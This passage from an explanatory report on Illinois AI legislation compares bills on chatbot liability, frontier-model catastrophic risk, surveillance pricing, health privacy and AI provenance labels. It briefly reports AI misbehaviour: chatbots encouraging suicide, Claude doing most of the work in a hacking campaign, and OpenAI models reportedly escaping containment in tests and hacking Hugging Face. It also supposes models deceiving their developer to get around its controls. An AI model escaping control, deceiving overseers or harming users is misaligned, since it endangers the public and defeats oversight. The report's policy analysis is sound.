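The differences between the bills matter more if the company does nothing and she hurts herself. Under SB 3384, any penalty would go to the state fund for the 988 line, and her family would have to rely on existing tort law for compensation. SB 3262 would let her recover the greater of her actual losses or $5,000 per violation, plus legal fees, if the missing crisis protocol directly caused a measurable injury. It would also let her bring a product defect claim. SB 3368 would make the company strictly liable if it had failed to check her age, get consent or lock her out, and she harmed herself at least partly because of the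 chatbot. She would not have to prove any other carelessness. Under SB 3502, she would need evidence of how the developer had designed and tested the system, and probably expert witnesses.

If she died, her family would generally sue through her estate under the state's wrongful death law. None of the bills sets up a separate procedure for bereaved parents.

### Why Ramakrishnan wanted more than lawsuits

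Ramakrishnan, the Yale professor who told senators that common-law suits were essential but insufficient, explains why at length in a law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Tort law applies to a new technology from its first day, even if no legislature has acted. Ramakrishnan argues that most of the regulation of AI developers will come from tort law for now, because so few rules bind them in advance.

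He prefers negligence to strict liability or product liability as the main basis for these suits, which puts him closer to SB 3502 than to HB 5044. The models behind chatbots can write software, give advice and act as agents, so a flexible standard of care suits them better than rules for a particular kind of product. A negligence standard also accounts for a technology's benefits to people other than its maker. A company that had to pay for every harm, while others got much of the benefit, might hold back something useful.

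He would still make negligence claims easier to win. He thinks courts should allow claims for emotional or economic injury when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. If the model's behavior closely resembled a crime or an intentional wrong, he would also let the plaintiff reach a jury without further proof of carelessness. A chatbot that encouraged a suicide would seem to meet that test, since a person who did the same could face criminal charges.

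A company that investigates the dangers of its own model creates evidence that plaintiffs can later use against it, so fear of lawsuits gives it a reason not to look. He thinks no change in liability rules can adequately fix this problem. The public depends on these companies to find the dangers because they know their models best. He therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to check, before anyone is hurt, that developers are investigating and reducing risks.

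This argument favors the parts of the bills that apply before anyone is injured. Under SB 3262, an outsider would have done the audits, and SB 3502 would have rewarded a company for documenting its tests. One provision of SB 3368 could discourage companies from looking for signs that a user is suicidal, because a company that knew and did nothing would be liable to her even if its general methods were adequate. But the bill also requires reasonable methods of detection, so a company could not safely avoid looking.

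### Free speech and changing software

Abbate, of the Software and Information Industry Association, told senators that liability for the ideas AI produces "would undoubtedly violate the First Amendment". Her argument doesn't depend on chatbots having rights, because the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information. A company that fears lawsuits may make its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide, medicine or violence at all, even with a worried parent or a novelist.

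The objection is strong against SB 3368's provisions on "harmful information", because a court would have to judge what the chatbot told the user. It is weaker against a ban on feigned distress or a requirement to show a hotline number, though companies might challenge the hotline requirement as compelled speech. Plaintiffs' lawyers try to avoid the problem by suing over design. Matthew Bergman, whose law center represents the Habib family, calls the emotional intimacy of these chatbots the result of "deliberate design decisions". Suing over design doesn't fully answer the objection, because users experience a chatbot's design mostly through its words.

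"Undoubtedly" was too strong in any case, because tort law already holds people liable for some speech, such as defamation and fraud. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a 14-year-old's death. The judge declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. That decision does not bind Illinois courts, and higher courts may disagree.

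Abbate also objected that product law is a poor fit for AI, which constantly evolves and responds to whatever people type. The same point came up in May at the House hearing on HB 5044. Aden Hizkias of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, described chatbots in a letter to lawmakers as "dynamic digital services", according to Axios' *Illinois lawmakers debate new AI guardrails* (2026). NetChoice (2026), whose members include large technology companies, added that no developer can foresee every output of a system with millions of parameters. It warned that liability for unforeseeable answers would treat careful and careless companies alike.

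SB 3502 addresses much of this. It covers only dangers that a developer knew or should have known about, and its presumption in favor of well-tested products gives careful companies an advantage. By April 2026 any developer could predict that some users would talk about suicide, even though no one can predict a chatbot's exact words. The bill is weaker on timing. It has courts judge a product as of the moment it "left the developer's control", but ChatGPT arguably never leaves OpenAI's control, because the company runs and updates it continuously. A court would have had to decide which version to judge. On the other hand, unlike a kettle manufacturer, a company with that kind of control can fix its product overnight.

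### Small firms and age checks

At the House hearing in May, Zack Kahn of the American Innovators Network repeated the argument against a patchwork of state laws, this time on behalf of start-ups. He agreed that minors who use chatbots need "meaningful protections" but said that separate state standards would put small companies out of business without slowing the largest ones.

The four bills treat small companies differently. SB 3502 exempts deployers with fewer than 20 employees or fewer than 10,000 users, but has no such exemption for developers. Under SB 3368, the attorney general would have had to consider a company's size and resources when deciding which methods were reasonable. SB 3262 and SB 3384 have no size threshold. The protocols would probably cost a small company little, since the main step is to detect a crisis and show a phone number. But an outside audit every two years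 is a fixed expense, which is a heavier burden for a start-up than for OpenAI.

Warnick (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, warned that under the Illinois liability bills a manufacturer that built a language model into its product could become liable for a component it neither made nor fully understood. That risk seems smaller under SB 3502, which holds a deployer liable as a developer only if it substantially changes the system or deliberately misuses it. The risk is greater under SB 3368, which places its duties on the business that deploys a chatbot and expressly excludes the developer that licenses the technology. Under that bill, a dentist who rented a chatbot for the practice's website could not disclaim liability for its bad advice.

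Age checks are a problem for adults too, because a company cannot identify children without checking everyone. SB 3368 would have required companies to check the age of every companion chatbot user. They would have had to delete the information immediately, unless another law required them to keep it, and could not have used it for anything else. This would have reduced the risk of a leak or resale, but adults would still have had to provide some evidence of age before discussing anything private. A parent's consent would not have given the parent any special access to the child's conversations.

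NetChoice opposed SB 316, a later chatbot bill, arguing that companies would collect more personal data to avoid liability for overlooking a minor. The attorneys general who sued in October accuse OpenAI of doing too little to find out whether its users were children, but also of collecting children's data without proper consent. SB 3262 bars the manipulative features for minors without explaining how a company should identify them. Ellman's bill avoids the need to identify minors because its suicide protocol protects users of every age.

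Her approach also went the furthest. In May, the Senate passed SB 316, which includes a suicide protocol close to the one in SB 3384, the Illinois General Assembly's text shows. Rezin's bill went back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state bills, lists SB 3368 and SB 3262 as failed in 2026, although neither formally expires until January 2027.

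## The rival bills on catastrophic harm from the most advanced models

Unlike the chatbot bills, which dealt with injuries to individual users, three other bills on the 9 April agenda dealt with disasters, such as a frontier model (one of the most advanced general-purpose AI models) helping someone make a chemical weapon. Cunningham presented SB 3444, the OpenAI initiative, and Edly-Allen presented SB 3261 and SB 3312. All three were meant to get developers to publish how they test for such dangers. Cunningham's bill would have protected developers from lawsuits if they published, while Edly-Allen's would have fined large developers that did not.

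### What each bill would have done

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, contains a liability shield for "critical harms". A critical harm must involve the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have either helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or done something without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

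A developer that had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly would have been safe from liability if it had published a safety protocol, followed it until the model's release, and published a report on its test results at release. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of the company's tests, danger thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity. A developer could skip both documents if it didn't expect a new model to be materially different from one it had already evaluated. A developer that already had a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. The bill's text makes the last two options alternatives, though Cutinello's report describes them as requirements.

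The bill required none of this, and a company that published nothing would only have lost the shield. The only violation the bill defines is making a false statement to the attorney general about an agreement with a federal agency, and it sets no penalty for that.

SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, is much stricter. Large developers would have had to publish and follow a plan that, if it worked, would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime on its own, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Chatbot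 companies would also have had to publish plans for protecting children. Rep. Daniel Didech filed a bill with the same title in the House, HB 4705, according to the Illinois General Assembly.

SB 3312, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), uses the same definition of catastrophic risk but does not cover children. The bill is evidently based on California's law, because one clause on federal reporting rules still mentions reports "to the State of California". The bill would also have set up a consortium to plan ILCompute, a public computing cluster for research, preferably at the University of Illinois.

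The table compares the three bills as the senators introduced them. Revenue includes that of a company's affiliates.

| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 3312 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 training operations, or over $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 operations; also chatbots with at least 1 million monthly users that minors are likely to use | Over 10^26 operations |
| Companies | Any developer of such a model | Mainly developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue and chatbot providers with at least $25 million | Mainly developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
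| Main duties | None, but publishing a protocol and a report earns the shield | Publish and follow a plan; keep unreasonably dangerous models out of use; hire an outside auditor every year | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report with each new model |
| Deadlines | Report due at release | 15 days to report a serious incident, 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries of risks from internal use every three months | The same, but a developer could propose another reasonable schedule for the summaries |
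| Enforcement | No fines | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation for developers, $50,000 for chatbot providers | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
| Victims' lawsuits | Blocked if the developer meets the conditions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

SB 3444 covers the most developers because it has no revenue threshold and a company can qualify on computing costs alone. That breadth would have given more companies the bill's shield, whereas in a bill that imposes duties it would burden small firms.

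Edly-Allen's two bills differed in what they would have let a company do. SB 3312 would have required a developer to describe how it "approaches" catastrophic risk and then keep to that description. SB 3261 would also have prohibited it from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, even if its plan allowed it. The bills also differed on which incidents a developer would have to report. Thieves who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, could run it without the developer's safeguards. SB 3261 would have required a report of any such theft, while SB 3312 would have required one only if someone had died or been hurt.

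Both bills would have required smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but neither would have fined them for failing to do so. SB 3261 would have let the attorney general revise the definitions by rule as the technology changed. Under SB 3312, the state's technology department could only have recommended changes to the legislature and governor.

Under SB 3261, an auditor would have checked whether a developer had followed its plan, whether the plan was too vague to check, and whether the developer had hidden too much from the public. The auditor would not have had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) similarly describes the audits in SB 315, the later bill that kept the idea, as a check on companies' compliance "with their own standards". SB 3261's ban on unreasonable risk would have partly made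 up for this limit, since the attorney general could have sued a developer that followed a bad plan. But the bill doesn't define "unreasonable", so a court would have had to decide what it meant.

### What a developer would owe for $2 billion of damage

Suppose a man uses a frontier model to work out how to make a chemical weapon, which he releases in a Chicago freight terminal. Nobody dies, but the contamination causes $2 billion in property damage. The model's developer earns well over $500 million a year. It published its safety documents and followed them, but it carelessly skipped a routine test that would have shown how easily a user could get around the model's refusals.

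Under SB 3444, this developer would owe nothing to the property owners or the state. The owners could overcome the liability shield only by proving that the developer had acted intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness usually means knowing of a serious danger and going ahead anyway. Even then, the owners would have to win their case under ordinary tort law.

If the damage had been $900 million, the shield would not have applied, because the harm would have been too small. The developer could have owed the full amount for ordinary carelessness. The bill's incentives are backward, because it could make a company pay for a smaller disaster but not for a larger one.

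Under SB 3261, the developer would have to report the incident to the attorney general within 15 days of discovering it. If the man might strike again, the developer would have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as reporting late or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Each fine would be at most 0.05% of the damage. Lawsuits from the property owners would be a larger threat, because the bill leaves existing tort law alone and they could still sue for the full $2 billion. The developer's published plan might help them show what it knew and had promised to do.

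Under SB 3312, the developer would send the report to the state's emergency management agency, with the same deadlines. The attorney general could seek the same maximum fine if the developer failed to report or broke its own framework, but could not seek a fine merely because it released a dangerous model. The owners could sue under this bill too.

The result changes if the man causes the damage by hacking. The three bills count a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human involvement. If he directs the attack himself and uses the model for help at each step, none of them applies, leaving no shield, no duty to report and only ordinary tort law. If he types one instruction and the model chooses the targets and breaks in by itself, all three might apply, depending on whether one instruction counts as meaningful involvement.

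### OpenAI and Anthropic take opposite sides

The trade publication PPC Land saw OpenAI's support for SB 3444 as a shift from defending itself against restrictive bills to backing a permissive one. The magazine WIRED broke the story, and Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, relayed it the day after Cunningham presented the bill. OpenAI's public reasons were general. A spokesperson told WIRED that the bill's approach would reduce "the risk of serious harm" from the most advanced systems while still letting people and businesses use them, according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. At the hearing, Niedermeyer had also argued for consistent state laws. Neither argument explains why a company needs protection from lawsuits in return for publishing its safety procedures.

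Anthropic came out against the bill the following week. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" and said that a good transparency law should hold companies accountable. "All liability" was an exaggeration, since the shield would not have covered reckless developers or harms below the thresholds. Anthropic supported SB 3261 instead.

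Anthropic also had less to lose from SB 3261 than its stance might suggest. When it endorsed California's law on advanced models, it wrote that the law would formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed. Much of SB 3261 was similar to that law. But the yearly audit and the ban on unreasonable risk went beyond the practices Anthropic had described, and a company that only wanted to keep its costs down would have preferred Cunningham's bill.

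Nearly all the legal experts who commented sided with Anthropic. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Munis that the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores the defendant's state of mind. A company that uses explosives, for example, can owe damages even if it was careful. SB 3444 would instead have excused even carelessness, which Lior called "setting the bar very low". Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase AI developers' liability, found the approach "pretty indefensible" because companies would get near-total protection in exchange for very little. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*.

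SB 3261 would have required plans to manage the risk of a model causing a child's death, injury or severe distress, and reports of deaths and injuries. It would have fined companies that failed to comply, but it gave families no new right to compensation. Munis also reported that the bill would make developers liable if a model caused such harm, but the text has no such rule.

### The case for a shield and the case against it

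There is a serious argument for some kind of shield. Ramakrishnan's point is that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating their own models, and a shield that depends on publication gives them a reason to test and tell the public. A developer would also know in advance what it has to do, which is harder under a negligence standard, particularly for a technology this new.

The argument against the shield is that the threat of damages gives developers a financial reason to take precautions. Suppose another month of testing costs a developer $10 million and lowers the chance of a $2 billion disaster from 1% to 0.1%. If the developer would have to pay for the damage, testing cuts its expected bill from $20 million to $2 million, which more than covers the cost. With the shield, the developer would spend the same $10 million without saving anything in damages. It might test anyway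 to protect its reputation or avoid stricter laws, and many people at these companies care whether their products kill anyone. But the shield removes a financial reason to be careful in the cases where carelessness would do the most harm.

Lawsuits are a weaker deterrent for the largest disasters, because no company can pay out more than it has. If a disaster costs $500 billion, the threat of lawsuits gives a developer worth $50 billion no reason to worry about the other $450 billion. That is a good argument for rules that apply before a disaster, like those in SB 3261, but not for also taking the lawsuits away.

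SB 3444 was a bad version of the bargain, even for someone who likes the idea. It set no minimum standard for the tests or safeguards, so a company could publish a weak protocol, follow it and be protected. The company had to follow the protocol only until it released the model, although the protocol was supposed to include monitoring afterward. The company could also black out trade secrets without explaining what it had removed, which neither of Edly-Allen's bills allowed.

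Illinois would have received little new information in return. SB 3261's findings note that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and California and New York had passed laws requiring them. SB 3444 also treated compliance with another state's similar rules as compliance with its own, so a developer that followed California's law might have gained immunity in Illinois without publishing anything more.

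The recklessness exception makes this worse. A company that tests thoroughly, finds a serious danger and releases the model anyway is likely to look reckless, while one that tests superficially and finds nothing looks only careless and keeps its liability shield. The bill would again have made not knowing the safest legal position, which is the problem a shield is supposed to solve.

In a statement about the theft of advanced models on Sen. Chuck Schumer's website, Mackenzie Arnold suggested that Congress could combine strict liability with a safe harbor that developers could apply for. That design is better than SB 3444's because someone could reject a developer's application. Under SB 3444, a developer could rely on documents that no official had approved, and a court might first examine them after a disaster.

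### The evidence on biological weapons and hacking

The Secure AI Project supported SB 3261. According to Cutinello, the group's Wisor told senators that at least three leading companies had tested their own models and reported that these "may provide meaningful uplift" to beginners who want to make a biological weapon. Uplift means help beyond what a person could get from other sources, such as textbooks and search engines. Wisor also said that advanced AI had enabled several cyberattacks in the previous year.

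The companies' documents support the biological claim only as a possibility. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. That July, OpenAI classed ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, but said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Google reported in August that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an early-warning threshold for this type of risk. None of the three companies had shown that a novice with a chatbot could make a weapon.

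Hacking was the best-documented danger raised at the hearing, because there were real victims. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations and broken into a few. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. A court could well regard four decisions as meaningful human involvement. In that case, none of the three Illinois bills would have covered even a billion-dollar attack of this kind.

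AI's hacking ability grew quickly after the hearing. In May 2026 Transformer reported that Google had caught criminals using AI to exploit a previously unknown software flaw, the first known case outside a laboratory. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and its tests of a new version of Anthropic's Mythos model suggested that the growth might be even faster. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* credits Mythos with changing minds in a federal government that had earlier scrapped safety testing requirements.

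In July, OpenAI's own models escaped containment during internal tests and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. SB 3261 would probably have required a report of this incident, because it covered a loss of control that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt. SB 3312 counted a loss of control only if it caused death or injury, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if the models had also deceived the company to get around its controls. SB 3444 did not require incident reports.

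By late 2026, Wisor's warning about hacking looked understated, but his biological claim still rested mainly on companies' judgments of what their models might make possible.

### OpenAI gives up the shield

About five weeks after the hearing, OpenAI changed its position. Niedermeyer wrote in testimony to the Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", Transformer reported. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. The company had not commented on the safe harbor, and some people had taken its silence as an endorsement.

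This is hard to accept, because SB 3444 makes the protocol and the report conditions for the shield, and without the shield a developer would have had no reason to produce them. OpenAI could hardly have supported the bill for its safety rules and overlooked the provision they all depended on. When Miller reposted the story on the Illinois politics site Capitol Fax (*It’s just a bill*, 2026), one reader offered the more ordinary explanation that people file bills with the best terms they can imagine so that they have something to bargain away. That is plausible, although the public argument in April gave no sign that OpenAI was bargaining.

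OpenAI reversed its position and joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, which succeeded SB 3261 and included yearly outside audits. Transformer thought this was the first time OpenAI had supported such audits in a state bill. An OpenAI spokesperson said that getting legislation right was an iterative process and that the company would now do all it could to get SB 315 enacted. Wisor, who had argued for audits from the start, called the two companies' support "a very positive change".

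SB 3444 and Edly-Allen's less demanding bill, SB 3312, both went back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* and *SB3312*. Although OpenAI had begun to favour outside checks, in September it joined Google in opposing a Massachusetts proposal that would require developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models for catastrophic risks. Anthropic supported that proposal too, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

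## The bills on privacy, pricing, health care, schools, state agencies and data centers

The remaining 40 bills on the April agenda mostly concerned commerce and everyday records, such as shop prices, health data in phone apps, and access to doorbell camera video. Senator Robert Peters, a Chicago Democrat, wanted to use the pricing bill, SB 2255, to ban surveillance pricing, in which an algorithm uses a person's data to set that person's price. The bill had more than 400 supporters, including the state AFL-CIO, a grocery workers' union, Consumer Reports and the Illinois Trial Lawyers Association, according to his *Peters presents plans to protect Illinois consumers from surveillance based pricing*.

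### How surveillance pricing works

A seller that charges everyone the same price misses out on money from customers who would have paid more and from those who leave because the price is too high. Personal data help the seller guess which customers are which. Peters cites a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, begun in July 2024, which found that retailers use clues such as a shopper's mouse movements, online cart contents and location.

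Suppose an online pharmacy buys humidifiers for $30 each, and three people want one. Ana, whose baby has a cough, would pay up to $90, Ben up to $70 and Carla up to $45. If the pharmacy has to charge everyone the same price, $70 earns it the most, because two people buy and it makes $40 on each. At $90 it would make $60 from Ana alone, and at $45 it would make only $15 from each of the three.

With data on its customers, the pharmacy can earn more by charging them different prices. Its software quotes Ana $88 because she searched for infant cough remedies at 2 am and went straight to the checkout. It quotes Carla $44 because she has been comparing prices on other sites.

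| | Most they would pay | With one price | With personal prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $90 | Pays $70 | Pays $88 |
| Ben | $70 | Pays $70 | Pays $68 |
| Carla | $45 | Does not buy | Pays $44 |
| Pharmacy's profit | | $80 | $110 |

Carla benefits because she would otherwise have gone without. Ana pays $18 more because her baby is ill. The three shoppers together are $15 worse off, measured by the gap between the most each was willing to pay and what each did pay, while the pharmacy makes an extra $30.

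The result depends on how much each shopper is willing to pay. If Carla had been willing to pay $60, the best single price would have been $60, and everyone would have bought. Compared with that price, personal prices just below each shopper's limit would have cost Ana $28 more and Ben $8 more, and saved Carla $1.

Competition could protect Ana, since another shop might sell her a humidifier for $70, but she has little reason to look if she thinks everybody sees $88. Supporters stressed this secrecy when they launched the bill outside a Chicago grocery store in March (Economic Security Illinois Action, *New Legislation to Ban Companies from Secretly Charging Different Prices*, 2026). Capitol News Illinois reported that a House bill, HB 4248, began as a milder proposal that would have made companies disclose such pricing and let customers opt out.

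The evidence that companies can set individual prices is stronger than the evidence of how often they do. The trade commission's findings, as Senator Robert Peters describes them, cover the data that retailers use, not how many shoppers paid more or how much more they paid. Erion Malasi, the policy director at Economic Security Illinois Action (2026), said the individual price is "often higher than what the market would dictate", but gave no figures. By the end of May, Peters' *Peters leads measure to protect consumers from AI driven discrimination* (2026) used the more careful wording that stores "may be" charging certain customers more. A senator could support a ban on privacy grounds without knowing the average overcharge, but would need that figure to show that a ban would make groceries cheaper.

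### What SB 2255 would have banned

Peters filed the bill in February 2025. It missed a committee deadline that April and came back in January 2026, and eight other senators had signed on by the day of the hearing, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB2255* (2025). The original text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Surveillance-Based Price and Wage Discrimination Act* (2025), covers pay as well as prices. Algorithms that set individual wages could have used only data about the job itself or what it cost the employee to do the work. Employers would also have had to explain the method before hiring and give employees a way to check the data.

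In February 2026 Peters filed a replacement that left wages out. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 2255* (2026) bans any customized price that depends even partly on personal data, unless the seller can show that one of several exceptions applies. The main ones are:

- a difference in the cost of serving different customers;
- a discount with published conditions that any customer could meet, such as joining a mailing list;
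- a published discount for a familiar group, such as teachers, veterans or students;
- a loyalty program with the same prices for every member who qualifies.

The pharmacy could therefore still charge Carla more for delivery to a remote farm or give her an advertised discount for older customers, but it could not charge Ana more because of her late-night searches.

Two parts of the amendment go further than its title suggests. It bans random price differences online, even if the seller uses no personal data. A website that showed half its visitors $68 and the other half $72, to learn which price earned more, would break the law. It also bans electronic shelf labels in grocery stores larger than 10,000 square feet. These labels show every customer the same price at any given moment, so they are only loosely connected to surveillance pricing, but the ban also covers QR codes, which could show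 a different price on each customer's phone. Workers have to change paper labels by hand, which may be one reason a grocery workers' union liked the bill.

The penalties help explain why trial lawyers supported the bill and businesses feared it. Ana, who lost $18, could have sued for at least $3,000 under the original text and at least $5,000 under the amendment, plus her legal fees. A pharmacy that did the same to 1,000 customers would have risked $5 million in damages. The attorney general could also have sued under either version.

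### The lenders' objection

The American Financial Services Association's *AFSA Illinois SB 2255 Surveillance Pricing Comment Letter* (2026) presented consumer lenders' case on the first day of the hearings. Lenders base interest rates on a borrower's income, assets and other signs of ability to repay. If 5% of one group of borrowers default and 1% of another, charging both groups the same rate makes the second pay for the first group's defaults. The association warned that without data on borrowers' ability to repay, lenders would lend more cautiously or charge more overall.

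SB 2255 partly allows this. Expected defaults are arguably a cost of serving a customer, and the bill exempts a lender that refuses to offer particular terms because of a credit report. But many lenders rely on their own models and on data that isn't in credit reports, so the association had a point when it called the exemption too narrow.

Its other complaints were weaker. It objected that "surveillance data" and "automated decision system" had no clear definitions, but the 2025 text defines both. It also quoted a phrase about "continuous, systematic collection" of information that is in neither version of the bill. Consumer Reports, which testified in favor, described the exceptions in the February amendment, so the two sides were partly arguing about different texts. Consumer Reports also said the ban applied to the price of a "tangible good", but both versions cover services too, which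 is why lenders were worried.

On 21 May Peters filed another version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 320* (2026), which gave lenders most of what they wanted. It exempts banks, credit unions and state-licensed lenders. It also drops the $5,000 minimum, so a customer would have to show actual damage to sue. Unlike both earlier versions, it does not exempt insurers. The Senate passed the surveillance pricing ban on 31 May as part of HB 4248.

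### Rents and tickets

Two bills dealt with a different pricing problem: competing landlords using the same software to set rents. A landlord who raises an apartment's rent from $1,500 to $1,650 normally risks losing the tenant to a cheaper building nearby. If nearby landlords follow the same software's advice, they may all raise their rents together, leaving the tenant nowhere cheaper to go. Because the landlords don't need to speak to each other, it is harder to prove that they made an agreement.

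The Illinois General Assembly's *Preventing Algorithmic Rent Fixing in the Rental Housing Market Act* (2025), Sen. Graciela Guzmán's SB 1996, would have banned landlords from buying rent-setting services and made a violation a form of consumer fraud. Sen. Mike Simmons's bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3678* (2026), would also have banned coordinating rents by any other means. In *Guzmán supports renters by cracking down on landlords and AI corporations*, a release about a later version, SB 343, the Illinois Senate Democrats blame rent-setting platforms for "artificial, double-digit rent increases". Software can also recommend a higher rent because apartments are scarce, so an increase alone doesn't show that landlords have stopped competing.

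A fourth pricing bill, Sen. Steve Stadelman's SB 3602, was aimed at bots that buy event tickets.

### Health data outside the doctor's office

The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to doctors, hospitals and health insurers, but not to most phone apps. The ACLU of Illinois' *HB 3494*, a page on the House version of the health data bill, describes apps that record heart rates, menstrual cycles, sleep and travel, and that can share or sell the data with little or no consent.

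SB 2273, Sen. Celina Villanueva's *Protect Health Data Privacy Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025), would have let companies use a person's health data only with consent or when strictly needed to provide something the person had asked for. Clicking "agree" on general terms of use would not have counted as consent. Selling the data would have required a separate signed document that named the buyer, explained the purpose and expired after a year. People would have had the right to get their data deleted, usually within 45 days, and police would generally have needed a warrant to obtain it.

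The bill applies to AI because its definition of health data includes guesses about a person's health. If a store's software guesses from a customer's shopping that she is probably pregnant, and the store uses that guess to advertise to her, the guess counts as health data even though she never told anyone.

The bill also bans geofencing around health care providers. A geofence is a virtual boundary that detects the phones inside it, so an advertiser could use one to find people who visit an abortion clinic or a cancer center and send them messages. The bill defines a geofence as a boundary of no more than 1,750 feet, about a third of a mile. Under a literal reading, an advertiser could avoid the ban by drawing the boundary at 1,800 feet, although the bill's consent rules might still apply.

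The attorney general could have enforced the law, and people could have sued for at least $1,000 over a careless violation and $5,000 over a reckless or intentional one, the same amounts as under the state's biometric privacy law. Private lawsuits were the kind of enforcement the technology industry most wanted senators to avoid. The concern for small businesses has some merit here, because the bill covers businesses of any size and counts the purchase of medication as health data. A corner shop whose loyalty card records that a customer bought cough syrup would have needed a health privacy policy and the customer's consent.

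### Home cameras and immigration records

Ellman's SB 3278 would have extended the state's household privacy law to home security systems. A doorbell camera company would have needed the owner's written permission for each investigation before sharing video with the police, according to LegiPlex's *Illinois 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills*, so blanket consent in the terms of service would not have been enough. Other people the camera filmed, such as neighbors walking past, would have had no say in whether the video was shared.

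The bill also states that nothing in the household privacy law lets police pass this data on for federal immigration purposes. Two of Guzmán's bills had similar aims. The Illinois General Assembly's *Privacy of Criminal Justice Data Act* (2025), SB 1858, would have required companies that store or buy criminal justice data under contracts with state agencies or local governments to certify that they would not share it with Immigration and Customs Enforcement or for civil immigration enforcement. The bill would have created two overlapping acts. One mainly covered criminal histories and required the certification under penalty of perjury, while the other covered all criminal justice information and didn't mention perjury.

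Guzmán's other bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB1995* (2025), would have stopped most private organizations from keeping records of Illinois residents' immigration or citizenship status. Its synopsis lists exemptions for government agencies, universities and financial institutions, but not for employers in general. Federal law requires employers to keep a form on which each new worker states whether they are a citizen, so the bill would have needed another exemption to be workable.

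### How AI-made media gets a label, and how the label disappears

Edly-Allen's SB 3263, the *Artificial Intelligence Provenance Data Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), was meant to help people find out whether a picture, video or recording came from an AI system. It relies on provenance labels, which are machine-readable notes inside the content that record where it came from.

A program can attach a label in two common ways. It can write the label into the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the picture or sound, often with a digital signature that reveals tampering. It can also add a watermark, a pattern of changes to the pixels or sound that people don't notice but software can detect. Metadata can hold more detail, but watermarks usually last longer. Heavy editing or compression can still damage a watermark.

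Suppose someone uses a popular image generator to make a fake photograph of a collapsed bridge in Peoria. Under SB 3263, the generator would have to add a label with the company's name, the model's name and version, the time and a unique identifier. If the person then posted the picture on a large social media site, the site would have to look for the label, tell users that it exists and let them read it. Anyone could upload the picture to a free tool on the AI company's website to check whether that company's system had made it.

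If a user then sends a friend a screenshot of the picture, the screenshot is a new file without the old metadata, and the friend's phone has nothing to detect unless a watermark has survived. Websites can also remove metadata when they shrink pictures to save space. The bill would have barred large platforms from knowingly stripping labels where this was technically feasible, but it could not stop people from taking screenshots, so a missing label would not prove that a picture was real.

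The bill would have required new cameras and phones to label real pictures by default, with a way for the owner to opt out. The idea was that people might eventually trust labeled photographs and be suspicious of unlabeled ones. That would have taken years, because the rule would have covered only devices made after the law took effect.

Downloadable models are a harder problem, since users who run them on their own computers can often turn the labeling off. SB 3263 would have forbidden websites from knowingly offering models that don't add labels. But its fines, up to $5,000 per violation, would have applied to AI companies, large platforms and device manufacturers, not the websites that host models. The attorney general could still have asked a court to order those websites to comply. The bill also has a drafting slip, in that it requires the free tool to accept text but doesn't require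 AI systems to label text.

The bill would have exempted AI companies with up to a million monthly users and platforms with up to two million, so it would not have covered many start-ups. It set no size threshold for device manufacturers or websites that host models. The bill returned to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3263* (2026).

### AI in hospital bills and customer service

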